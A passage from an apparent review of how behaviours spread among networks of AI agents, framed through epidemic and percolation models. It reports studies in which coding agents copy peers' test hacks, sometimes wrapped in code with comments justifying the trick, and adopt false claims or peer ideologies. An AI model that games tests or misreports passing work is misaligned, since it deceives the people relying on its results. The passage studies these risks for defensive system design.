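The trick could also spread through a natural-language plan. Llama 3.3 70B never hacked after reading the Qwen-based agent's code, but it hacked in 16% of runs after reading a single plan from that agent. When an ordinary model wrote the plans, the rate was zero. Llama could therefore carry out the trick, and it may have failed to copy it from the code only because it didn't notice what the code did.

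### When a rare cheat becomes common

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack spreads along a chain, in which each agent reads passing submissions from the agent before it. Suppose a small share *x* of those submissions are hacks, and each attempt starts with *k* submissions picked at random. The chance of reading a hack is then about *kx*, and the chance of reading two is negligible.

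Let *θ* be the probability that an agent produces a hack after reading exactly one, and *u* the probability that it passes the tests without a hack after reading none. The next agent's passing submissions then contain about *kxθ* hacks for every *u* honest passes. The share of hacks has been multiplied by

R = kθ / u

This factor, R, works like a reproduction number. A rare hack becomes more common if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. R is higher when agents copy readily. It is lower when they can solve the problems, because honest solutions then make up a larger share of what the next agent sees.

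To estimate *θ*, Hu and colleagues showed agents one hacked submission and four honest ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, which it solved no more than half the time on its own, R was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3). With five submissions in view, this means that agents shown one hacked example hacked about seven times for every ten times that agents shown none passed honestly.

But R exceeded 1 only when the hacked code included comments justifying the trick. R was below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets.

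The original Gemma-based agent usually submitted only the command that ended the tests. Over six steps of the chain, later agents wrapped the command in normal-looking code and added comments defending it, which a judge model rated as increasingly persuasive. The hack share jumped between the second and third steps and stayed high. The formula treats *θ* and *u* as fixed, so measuring R only on the first agent's code could miss a trait that becomes more infectious as agents rewrite it.

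To test whether honest work dilutes hacks, Hu and colleagues added correct solutions to the pool of candidate submissions. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading when added solutions made up about 53% of the pool. In the experiment, hacks multiplied when no solutions were added, persisted when added solutions made up 36% of the pool, and declined at 53% and 69%.

A reproduction number (R) below 1 rules out the spread of a behavior only when few agents have it. If agents need to see several examples before they copy a hack, it can still spread once it is common, even if it cannot spread while it is rare.

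### Gaining influence without being copied

A cheating agent can also gain influence even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each problem to one of four coding agents, based on their costs, past submissions and pass records. One of the four was a hacking agent. Several orchestrators chose it more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model in the same position, even when they had no information about cost, presumably because the hacks had improved its pass record. If the agents shared their work, this would also expose the others to more hacked code.

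In a second experiment, an agent combined four candidate solutions, one from the hacking agent, into a final answer and could see which had passed the tests. When only the hacking agent's solution had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23% of cases if the hacking agent was based on Qwen and 43% if it was based on Gemma. When at least one other agent's solution had also passed, the rate was below 1%. Here too, honest solutions limited the damage, so the risk is greatest on problems that the honest agents can't solve.

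### Do agents need repeated exposure?

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not need repeated exposure to adopt an accepted cheat. One example changed the behavior of most of them, and later examples had much less effect. Repetition still increased adoption in some cases, most clearly for Qwen3-235B.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* tested an even smaller exposure. Teams of three agents worked on different problems, each with a faulty test, alongside a scripted fourth teammate. This teammate either said nothing or posted one chat message, in which it admitted to cheating or explained why it had left the test failing.

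On DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% of agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. Across all seven models, the rates were much closer, at 63%, 66% and 56%. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did, which left little room for a message to change their rates. Timing also limited the effect, because the teammate posted only after the first test run, and most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the cheat before that run.

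However, a single neighbor can expose an agent to a trait more than once. In the teams of six studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent with an ideology could convert others, but it had 30 turns in which to message them. In a network model that counts only neighbors, this case would look the same as DeepSeek's single message.

The curves may differ in shape because of what each exposure adds. In the experiments that produced S-curves, agents learned only how many peers accepted a claim, so each peer added a little evidence. The first accepted cheat already shows that the trick works and that the system lets it through. A second one mostly repeats this, which would explain why later cheats had so little effect. Nobody has yet measured both curves on the same model with comparable tasks, so differences between models could also be responsible.

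### Why one exposure can be enough

An example may supply a working method, signal permission, fit what the agent already believes, or run into a rule that training instilled only weakly. Vaid's experiments bear mostly on method and permission, and four conditions on GPT-5.6 Luna allow a rough comparison of the two:

| | No cheat in view | One cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the system accepts cheats | 6% | 64% |
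| Acceptance stated or shown | 44% | 96% |

Measured as score differences, the effects of seeing a cheat and of acceptance add up almost exactly to their combined effect. The numbers come from separate experiments, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, either seeing a cheat or acceptance alone was enough to make many agents cheat, and each added to the other's effect. The 44% figure also shows that many agents could work out a cheat without an example.

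An unlabeled cheat may also signal permission, since it shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule. In one of Vaid's experiments, lone agents saw a working cheat with no author, which was meant to supply a method without a teammate. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. Attributing the same cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. In another experiment, however, agents copied cheats written by real agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84). The form of an example clearly matters, but which part of it matters is uncertain.

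The DeepSeek result is better evidence that the message gave agents permission to cheat. Most DeepSeek agents cheated even when their teammate was silent, so they already knew how. The teammate's message admitting to cheating contained no code and was about a different problem. In their explanations, 36% of the DeepSeek agents that cheated called cheating normal after the admission, compared with 2% when the teammate was silent. Some described it as the team's norm, although only one teammate had mentioned doing it.

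News about a peer can change an agent's behavior even when it contains no method to learn. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose suppliers under an environmental regulation that favored expensive, certified ones. When the prompt added that a peer company had received a fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% on Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% on Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, statistically clear in only two models. The models may have responded to the risk of a fine, so the change need not reflect what they consider acceptable.

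"Permission" may mean that an agent concludes the system wants code that passes the visible tests, or that it goes along with what its team accepts. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both in a setting without right answers. Models voted on whether to display an apple or a banana after hearing that their peers preferred the other fruit. Four of six models conformed more when the others would see their votes, and five of six conformed more when the peers had seen the room and knew more about it.

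Vaid's label experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. A note that the test was known to be faulty reduced copying on GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, which suggests that some agents had taken acceptance as evidence of what the task required. But many still copied, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Vaid also used a detector trained on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to look for signs that the model treated cheating as allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, and the model is much weaker than the others, so this result adds only a little support.

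There is less direct evidence that a trait spreads when it fits an agent's beliefs. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up a devotion to whales but not a belief in AI supremacy. Fit could explain this, but so could safety training that targets harmful ideas. The conflict that a faulty test creates for coding agents is also consistent with the idea, but a fair experiment would have to vary that conflict while keeping the method and the signs of permission the same.

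Weak training on a rule is the hardest explanation to test. In experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, average compliance ranged from 44% to 90% across models under identical conditions, and developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply. News of the fine had little effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, just as the chat message had little effect on models that always or never cheated.

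GPT-4.1 cheated only 9% of the time without an example but 86% of the time with one, so a single exposure can sway even a model that did not seem undecided. A model may rarely break a rule on its own although training reinforced that rule only weakly. Comparing models from different developers can't show whether weaker reinforcement makes a model easier to sway, because those models also differ in ability and in much else. Researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in how strongly training reinforced the rule.

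## Thresholds when one exposure is enough

When a single contact can pass on a trait, a small outbreak either fades or takes off, depending on how likely each link is to carry the trait and how many links each adopter has. Among 13 agents, the likelihood per link needed for a trait to take off is about six times higher in a chain than in a fully connected group. This comparison assumes that an agent with many links is as persuasive on each of them as an agent with one. If agents instead divide a fixed amount of communication among their recipients, the number of links no longer affects the threshold.

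### The reproduction number

A trait takes off only if its reproduction number, the size of each generation of adopters relative to the one before, is above 1. Suppose each adopter has four neighbors without the trait and converts each of them with probability 0.2. The reproduction number is then 0.8, so one adopter creates 0.8 new adopters on average, those create 0.64, and so on, for a total of four. If the probability is 0.3, the reproduction number is 1.2, and each generation is on average 1.2 times as large as the last until adopters start to run out of agents to convert. The factor R that Hu and colleagues calculated for copied hacks is a reproduction number.

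In a network, the typical adopter has more links than the typical agent. A trait travels along links, so it reaches an agent with ten links more often than an agent with one. But an adopter can't use the link through which the trait arrived to convert anyone new, so an adopter with *k* links has *k* − 1 left. If *T* is the probability that a link transmits the trait, the reproduction number is

R = T × Σk(k − 1) / Σk

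where both sums run over all the agents in the network. The formula assumes a large network in which links connect agents at random.

### When each link gets one chance

This formula comes from a model in which each adopter has one chance to convert each neighbor and no agent adopts twice. The model suits agents that read each teammate's report once and then decide. Newman solved it in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002) by treating it as percolation, which also describes how liquid seeps through porous rock. In this approach, the links that will transmit are chosen at random before the outbreak starts. The trait then reaches exactly the agents connected to the seed by a path of transmitting links.

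If few links transmit, these paths connect only small groups of agents. Above a certain probability, they join a sizable part of the whole network. This percolation threshold is the value of *T* at which R equals 1:

T_c = Σk / Σk(k − 1)

If every agent has the same degree *k*, the threshold is 1/(*k* − 1). Uneven degrees lower it. In one of Newman's examples, where most agents had few links and a small number had many, the threshold was 0.329, and simulations with 100,000 agents gave 0.32. A model with random mixing and the same average number of transmissions per adopter gave 0.558, so ignoring the network would have made the trait look much safer than it was. Even above the threshold, some outbreaks die early by chance.

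The probability *T* covers all the messages sent over a link while the adopter is active. If each message has probability *r* of converting the reader and the adopter sends *n* messages, then T = 1 − (1 − r)^n. A message that works 5% of the time has a 79% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts.

When adopters differ in how long they stay active, Newman's method uses the average *T*. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), this gives the correct threshold and average outbreak size but gets some other results wrong.

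While a trait is rare, hardly any agent has two neighbors with it, so the threshold depends only on the effect of the first exposure. The formula therefore works even for coding agents that respond strongly to the first case of cheating they see and weakly to later ones. For those agents, though, it would overestimate how far cheating eventually spreads, because it gives every later exposure the same effect as the first.

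### When agents can drop a trait and adopt it again

An agent can lose a trait when the software trims its context or another agent corrects it, and then pick it up again from the next message. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) uses a similar model for computer viruses, in which a cleaned computer can catch the same virus again. In the paper's data on 814 viruses, strains typically survived six to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks.

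Their explanation was that a few computers have a very large number of contacts. In the networks they simulated, the threshold disappeared as the network grew, so even a weak virus could persist, though on only a tiny share of computers. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, traced the disappearance to the largest hub. The hub infects its neighbors, recovers, and catches the virus back from one of them, so the threshold disappears in any network whose largest hub keeps gaining contacts as the network grows. If each computer could catch the virus only once, the neighbors could not reinfect the hub, and the threshold would disappear only where numbers of contacts are extremely uneven, as in the 2001 simulations.

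The condition for spread therefore has to count routes that return to the same agent. Let β be the probability per round that an adopter passes the trait along a link, and δ the probability per round that an adopter drops it. Let *A* be the table of links, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If *x* lists each agent's probability of having the trait, then while the trait is rare

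x(next round) ≈ (1 − δ)x + βAx

The first term is the adopters that keep the trait and the second is the new ones. Applying *A* again and again eventually multiplies the numbers by a fixed factor each time, which is the spectral radius, ρ(A). The outbreak grows if 1 − δ + βρ(A) is above 1, which is the same as

β/δ > 1/ρ(A)

The ratio β/δ is the strength per link, and *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the epidemic threshold as 1/ρ(A). For language-model agents, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the spectral radius, ρ(A), to unsupported claims, and *Contagion Networks* (2026) applies it to the preferences of agents that evaluate other agents' work.

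The condition is slightly pessimistic because it treats the states of neighboring agents as independent. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2014) showed that no outbreak can become large and lasting below 1/ρ(A), whether or not agents can adopt again. The true threshold may be higher. It is very close to 1/ρ(A) in a fully connected network, but further from it in a hub-and-spoke one.

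The condition matters less if agents almost never drop the trait. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in groups of language-model agents and fitted this model to the results. The fitted probability of dropping the claim, δ, was between 0 and 2.5% per round, depending on the wiring. With δ this low, almost any system with two-way links is above the threshold, and the wiring mainly determines how fast the claim spreads.

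### The four architectures compared

The spectral radius of a small system can be calculated by hand. Each agent starts with a number, which is replaced at every step by the sum of its neighbors' numbers. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step over the long run. If the 13 fully connected agents all start at 1, each number grows by a factor of 12 at every step, so the spectral radius is 12. In the hub-and-spoke system, if the hub starts at 1 and the 12 spokes start at 0, each spoke has a 1 after one step, and the hub has their sum, 12, after two. The numbers grow by a factor of 12 every two steps, so the spectral radius is √12 ≈ 3.46. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) proves both results for any number of agents.

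If each of the three team leaders in the hierarchy starts with a value of 1, then after one step the manager has 3 and each worker has 1. After two steps each leader has 6, with 3 from the manager and 3 from its workers, so the spectral radius is √6 ≈ 2.45. A two-way chain has a spectral radius of 1.95, just below 2, because the agents at the ends have one neighbor and the rest have two.

The table gives these values and the critical strengths that follow from them. The last two columns show how many other agents adopt on average under the other model, in which each link has one chance to transmit, with probability 0.3.

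| Architecture | Spectral radius | Critical strength per link | Adopters by starting point | Adopters from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (two-way) | 1.95 | 0.51 | End 0.43, middle 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical | 2.45 | 0.41 | Manager 1.71, leader 1.54, worker 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 3.46 | 0.29 | Hub 3.6, spoke 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Fully connected | 12 | 0.08 | Any agent 11.6 | 11.6 |

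A trait that starts at the end of the chain reaches the next agent with probability 0.3, the one after with probability 0.09, and so on, for an average of 0.43 adopters. The hub converts each of its 12 spokes with probability 0.3, for an average of 3.6 adopters. A spoke converts the hub with probability 0.3 and, through it, each of the other 11 spokes with probability 0.09, for an average of 1.29 adopters. The manager converts an average of 0.9 leaders out of three and 0.81 workers out of nine.

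The two models rank the architectures in the same order, but where a trait starts can affect its spread more than the architecture does. A trait that starts with the manager in the hierarchy reaches more agents than one that starts with a spoke in the hub-and-spoke system, even though the hierarchy has the smaller spectral radius.

The fully connected group differs from every other design in the table because it has many routes between any two agents. The other designs have exactly one, so a single link that fails to transmit cuts off every agent behind it. In the fully connected group, an agent can receive the trait directly from the seed or through any of 11 intermediaries. The chance that at least one of these 12 routes works is 75%, and including longer routes raises it to 97%.

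The difference grows with the size of the system. *Percolation on sparse networks* (Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová, 2014) shows that a large, sparse network without loops has no percolation threshold below 1. Unless transmission is certain, the share of agents the trait reaches shrinks toward zero as the network grows. This result applies to a long chain and to a hierarchy that grows by adding layers.

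A behavior that reaches only a small share of agents can still reach a large number of them. If every manager oversees five agents and the chance of spread per link is 0.3, each layer has on average 1.5 times as many adopters as the one above. The share need not be small in a hub-and-spoke system, because one agent is linked to all the others. With the same chance per link, a hub that adopts the behavior passes it to 30% of its spokes on average, no matter how many it has.

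### One-way pipelines

The chain in the table has two-way links, but in most pipelines work only moves forward. The spectral radius of such a pipeline is zero. In the hand calculation, the numbers move one place along the chain at each step and drop off the end, so none are left after 13 steps. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that any one-way network without loops has a spectral radius of zero. If a network has loops but no two share an agent, its spectral radius is exactly 1, and if some do share an agent, it is above 1. Sending the last agent's work back to the first would raise the pipeline's spectral radius from 0 to 1. In the two-way chain, every link is a loop and neighboring loops share an agent, so the spectral radius is above 1.

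When the spectral radius is zero, the trait cannot sustain itself because it never returns to an agent that has passed it on, but it may still spread widely in a single pass. With a 0.9 chance per link, a trait that starts with the first of 13 agents reaches the last one 28% of the time and converts 6.5 others on average. With certain transmission, it converts all 12. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) describes the same pattern in larger networks whose links mostly run one way, where a rumor can reach most of the system before it disappears. In a pipeline, the trait may disappear only after the last agent has delivered the work.

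Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found that a chain can also do worst on a task while scoring as the safest design on a spectral measure. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct updated a record of three values over 12 steps. The chain used one agent per step, the star had a judge combine four proposals, and the mesh had four agents criticize one another's proposals and vote. Over 100 trials of each design, the average total error was 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

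The spectral measure tracks whether one disturbance keeps growing. In this task, each agent in the chain also added new mistakes, and nothing averaged them out. If four agents make independent errors, averaging their answers halves the typical error, which is close to the gap Parks and Alharthi found. The star and the mesh also made at least four times as many model calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wiring.

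### Small systems have no sharp threshold

Strictly speaking, thresholds exist only in infinitely large networks. If agents can drop a trait, every outbreak in a finite network eventually dies out by chance. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras therefore define the threshold for a finite network by how long outbreaks last. The expected duration grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents below the threshold, but exponentially with some power of that number above it, so an outbreak above the threshold in a large system would outlast any realistic task.

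When a behavior gets one chance to spread across each link, the number of adopters rises gradually as transmission becomes more likely. Allard, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2012), in *Exact solution of bond percolation on small arbitrary graphs*, calculated the possible outcomes for a network of 20 points. The outcomes shifted toward large outbreaks when the chance of transmission per link was around 0.5 to 0.6, but there was no precise threshold.

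Their method also works for the 13 fully connected agents. The probability that exactly *m* agents end up with the trait, including the seed, is

P(m) = C(m) × (12 choose m − 1) × (1 − T)^(m(13 − m))

The middle factor is the number of ways to pick the other *m* − 1 adopters. The last factor is the probability that none of the links from adopters to the remaining agents transmits. *C(m)* is the probability that transmitting links connect all *m* adopters, and it comes from applying the same formula to smaller groups, starting with one agent.

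At the critical strength of 1/12, the seed converts an average of 2.7 of the 12 other agents, but in 35% of cases it converts none. The average rises to 8.3 at twice that strength and to 11.6 at a strength of 0.3. For a team of this size, the average starts to rise steeply near the threshold. A designer who keeps the system slightly below the threshold should still expect an occasional large outbreak.

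### Enough links for accuracy, few enough to contain errors

Links spread errors, but they also let agents compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a system can have enough links to be accurate and still keep errors from spreading widely. Their model follows one false claim and sorts agents into four states by what appears in their messages. A susceptible agent's work does not contain the claim. An exposed agent has received the claim but hasn't repeated it. An infectious agent uses the claim or passes it on as true. A corrected agent explicitly rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

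An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it before passing it on. An infectious agent can later correct itself, and a corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the evidence. Susceptible agents can also check the claim in advance and move straight to the corrected state. If all agents are alike, the reproduction number for the error is

R = q × τ × ρ(A)

Here τ is the expected number of exposures an infectious agent delivers over one link before it corrects itself, and *q* is the probability that an exposure leads to adoption. If exposed agents reject the claim twice as fast as they adopt it, and no agent checks in advance, *q* is one-third. If checking in advance keeps half the agents in the corrected state, *q* falls to one-sixth.

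To model accuracy, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent starts with its own answer, reads its neighbors' answers and goes with the majority. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time on their own, and each needs at least 16 neighbors to reach the target of 90%. Reading a single neighbor would not help, because an agent has to choose at random when the two answers differ.

The spectral radius of a two-way network is at least the average degree, which is at least the lowest degree. If accuracy requires every agent to have at least 16 neighbors, the spectral radius is therefore at least 16 and R is at least 16qτ. When 16qτ is 1 or more, no wiring can meet that requirement and also keep R below 1. When 16qτ is below 1, the safest accurate network gives every agent exactly 16 neighbors, provided such a network exists.

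With τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents accept the claim. If *q* is one-sixth, even a fully connected group stays below the threshold, so the wiring can be chosen for accuracy alone. If *q* is one-third, the spectral radius has to stay below 25, so networks in which every agent has 16 to 24 neighbors are both safe and accurate enough. If *q* is two-thirds, every network that is accurate enough has an R of at least 1.28, which is above the threshold.

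This impossibility holds only if every agent must be accurate. If only the final answer matters, a hub could read 16 workers and take a majority vote of the same 17 answers. That system's spectral radius is √16 = 4, and with *q* at two-thirds, R is only 0.32. An error that starts at the hub would still reach every worker directly. The accuracy benchmark also assumes that agents make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when they share a model. Correlated mistakes would make additional neighbors less useful without changing the risk of spread.

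Niu and colleagues also simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents, counting an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the claim. With *q* at one-third, the share of large outbreaks rose from 4.6% when every agent had 16 neighbors (R = 0.64) to 19.6% when every agent had 30 (R = 1.2). The increase was gradual, consistent with the 13-agent calculation.

### The test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues then ran an experiment with six agents on xAI's grok-4.3. They connected the agents in a ring (two neighbors each), a denser network (four each), and a fully connected group (five each). Each of the 36 tasks was a fictional question with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. They planted the wrong answer in one agent, and its neighbors saw that answer with a stated reliability of 80%.

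| Neighbors per agent | Direct adopters, on average | Share of exposed neighbors that adopted | Share of the five other agents that ever adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The number of direct adopters increased in proportion to the number of neighbors, as simple contagion with a fixed strength per link predicts. The last column comes from 12 of the tasks, in which the experimenters let the claim spread until it stopped. The claim's total reach increased from two neighbors to four, but not from four to five.

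These results follow almost entirely from the setup. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 went with the source that had the higher stated reliability and answered "unsure" when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources had a stated reliability below 80%, so one-third of agents could be persuaded. The number of neighbors determined how many of them the seed could reach at once. With four neighbors, the claim already reached every agent it could persuade, so a fifth added nothing. The experiment confirms that links create exposures, but it does not measure how often grok-4.3 would accept a colleague's mistake when no reliability is stated.

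### A fixed budget per sender

So far, each new link has added exposure without weakening the others. This is realistic when an agent posts one message that everyone reads. But an agent that has to write to each colleague separately in a limited number of turns can send fewer messages to each as its list of recipients grows.

Niu and colleagues call this a fixed sender budget. Let *b* be the total exposure that an infectious agent delivers before it corrects itself, divided equally among its recipients. If all agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one recipient, the reproduction number is

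R = q × b

for any wiring. To prove this, they divide each sender's entries in the table of links by its number of recipients. Each sender's entries then add up to 1, and the spectral radius of such a table is always exactly 1. Suppose that *qb* is 0.6 among the 13 agents. In the fully connected group, an adopter converts each of its 12 neighbors with probability 0.05. In the hub-and-spoke system, the hub also has a 0.05 chance with each spoke, while a spoke has a 0.6 chance with the hub. In both designs each adopter creates 0.6 new ones, as long as its neighbors don't already have the trait.

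Newman had found a stricter result for the model with one chance per link. If an agent with *k* neighbors converts each with probability *T*/*k*, no trait can take off in a large random network, however many neighbors each agent has. *T* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so an adopter's *k* chances would produce at most one conversion on average, and one of those chances goes to the neighbor that gave it the trait. In the model of Niu and colleagues, the budget can exceed 1, so a trait can still take off.

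Even with a fixed budget, wiring affects how far an outbreak spreads. When Niu and colleagues set *b* to 1.8 and *q* to two-thirds, R was 1.2 at every degree, yet the share of large outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. The theorem covers only the threshold, and in a group of 32 agents, a spreading claim soon reaches agents that already have it.

Real systems probably fall between the two extremes. Xie and colleagues fitted a model to their experiments and estimated a transmission probability per link of 0.92 in a layered chain and 0.37 in a decentralized mesh. This may be because agents attend less to each message when they receive more of them, although the systems also differed in other ways. A drop of this size would offset only part of the fully connected group's disadvantage, because going from the two-way chain of 13 agents to the fully connected group multiplies the spectral radius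 by about six, while the fitted probability fell by a factor of 2.5.

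## Thresholds when several exposures are needed

When one contact is enough to pass on a trait, extra links help it spread or, at worst, make no difference. When an agent needs several contacts, the effect depends on whether agents respond to the number of neighbors with the trait or to their share. If they respond to the share, extra links can also slow the spread, because each one may connect an agent to another neighbor without the trait. If they respond to the number, extra links don't slow it. A fully connected group can therefore be the easiest design to take over or the hardest. Detailed measurements on one small language model fit neither the number rule nor the share rule.

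### Threshold models

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. In his example of a crowd of 100 people, one person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of one has a threshold of two instead, only one person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so knowing the average threshold would not help to predict the outcome.

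Everyone in that crowd sees everyone else. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each agent a limited set of neighbors and a threshold φ, the share of those neighbors that must adopt before the agent does. One adopter is a share 1/*k* of the neighbors of an agent with degree *k*, so it can convert that agent alone only if φ is at most 1/*k*. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. A trait can spread from a very small seed through a large random network only if vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that extends across it, which requires

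Σ v(k) × k(k − 1) / Σk > 1

where both sums run over all agents and *v(k)* is the probability that an agent with *k* neighbors is vulnerable. This is the formula for the reproduction number in simple contagion, with vulnerability in place of the transmission probability.

Agents become less vulnerable to a single adopting neighbor as they gain neighbors. Suppose that every agent adopts once a quarter of its neighbors have. Then one adopting neighbor is enough only for agents with four or fewer neighbors. In a large random network, the condition for large cascades then holds only if agents have between about 1.1 and 3.9 neighbors on average. Below that range, there are too few links to connect the agents. Above it, most agents have so many neighbors that one adopter isn't enough to make them adopt. In Watts's simulations of networks with 10,000 agents, large cascades occurred in nearly this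 range.

Cascades were rare near the top of the range, but those that took off usually reached most of the network. A system in that part of the range can absorb many small disturbances and then change completely after another that looks the same. A long run of harmless incidents would therefore be weak evidence that such a system is safe.

### Wide bridges between groups

A long tie is a link between two parts of a network that otherwise have little contact. Long ties speed up simple contagion, because one of them is enough to start an outbreak somewhere new. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that long ties can slow complex contagion. Spread then depends on the width of the bridge between two groups, which is the number of links between them.

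When everyone within a team reads everyone else and agents adopt a behavior once two neighbors have, a single link cannot spread the behavior from a team that has fully adopted it to a second team. Three links can be enough. Two of them convert one member of the second team, that member and the third link convert another, and those two convert everyone else. With a threshold of three, the same steps require six links (three, then two, then one). In a strict hierarchy, each team has only one link to the rest of the system, through its leader.

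Among people, wide bridges are most common between groups that live near each other. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), this is why many innovations, from farm equipment to Twitter memberships, have spread geographically.

### A test with 1,528 people

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the argument on people recruited through health websites. Each participant had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't contact their buddies, but they received an email whenever one registered for a health forum closed to outsiders. In each of six trials, Centola randomly assigned people to one of two networks of equal size, with 98 to 144 members each. One network was clustered, so a person's buddies were often buddies of one another, while the other had random links. Each trial started with one seed in each network and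 ran for three weeks.

On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. A second message made people significantly more likely to register than one message did, and a third added a smaller increase. Repeated messages were also associated with stronger commitment. Fewer than 15% of people who registered after one message returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Centola did not randomly assign the number of messages, so people who received more may have differed in other ways.

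The design isolates the effect of wiring unusually well, because the two groups differed only in their wiring. But it doesn't show that people needed two messages. Each network had a single seed, so the first people to register must have done so after only one message. Registering was also easy, and Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for harder changes, such as going on a diet.

### When one contact is occasionally enough

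If agents have a small chance of adopting after one contact, long ties can again speed up the spread. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, started with a ring of *n* agents, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. If agents adopt once two neighbors have, a trait that starts with two adjacent agents advances by one agent per step in each direction and covers the ring in about *n*/2 steps.

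They then kept the links between immediate neighbors and replaced the rest with random long ties. Under a strict threshold of two, the trait no longer reaches everyone. But suppose that an agent with one adopting neighbor adopts with probability *q* at each step. The trait then creeps along the ring. Once the run of adopters is a little longer than √*n*, two of their long ties probably lead to the same distant agent. That agent adopts and starts a new run. Leaving out a factor that grows very slowly with *n*, the trait reaches every agent within about

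4√n / q

steps, whereas the original ring takes at least *n*/4. In a large enough network, the long ties are therefore faster if *q* is well above 1/√*n*.

Most systems of AI agents are not "large enough". With *q* at 5%, the formula gives a shorter time than *n*/4 only above about 100,000 agents. The evidence for smaller networks comes from simulations on real social networks, including those of 175 Chinese villages and 40 American colleges. In these simulations, agents always adopted the trait after two neighbors had, and had a 5% chance of adopting it after one. Rewiring a tenth of the links at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of agents in all five sets of networks. The trait also spread faster when links were added at random than when they were added between agents with a neighbor in common. But in rings of 500 agents, rewiring slowed the spread when *q* was very small.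 The result also requires that adopters rarely drop the trait, because otherwise the runs of adopters break up before they are long enough.

Wan, Riedl and Lazer reproduced both results in one model in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024). An agent adopts with probability *p₁* per exposure until it has met a set number of adopters, and with a higher probability *p₂* after that. Clustered links expose fewer agents than random links do, but expose more of them repeatedly. For example, if each agent has six neighbors, three initial adopters next to one another reach 14 others in the first step on a random network and six on a clustered one. More of those six get the repeated exposure that raises their chance of adopting to *p₂*.

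Wan and colleagues simulated every combination of the two probabilities in which *p₂* was at least as high as *p₁*. Under the conditions that favored clustering most, the trait reached at least 5% more of the agents on clustered networks than on random ones in only 22% of the combinations. In the rest, random networks did as well or better. Clustering helped only if *p₂* was at least 1.9 times *p₁*, and studies of people rarely find a ratio above two. Clustering helps in more combinations when agents have fewer neighbors or a shorter period of influence. Centola's experiment probably had both features, so Wan and colleagues see no conflict between its result and theirs.

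On random networks, the trait takes off when *p₁* exceeds

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

where *T* is the number of rounds for which an adopter stays influential. With one round, this is 1/(*k* − 1), the percolation threshold for simple contagion. With six neighbors, the threshold is 20% if adopters are influential for one round and 4.4% if they are influential for five.

The 22% is a share of possible combinations, not of the traits that actually occur, so we can't use it to estimate how often clustering would help among AI agents. The model may still explain why clustered networks spread weather claims further in the experiments by Banerjee and Moghaddas but did not spread cheating further in Vaid's, where one example was often enough.

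### The 13 agents under two rules

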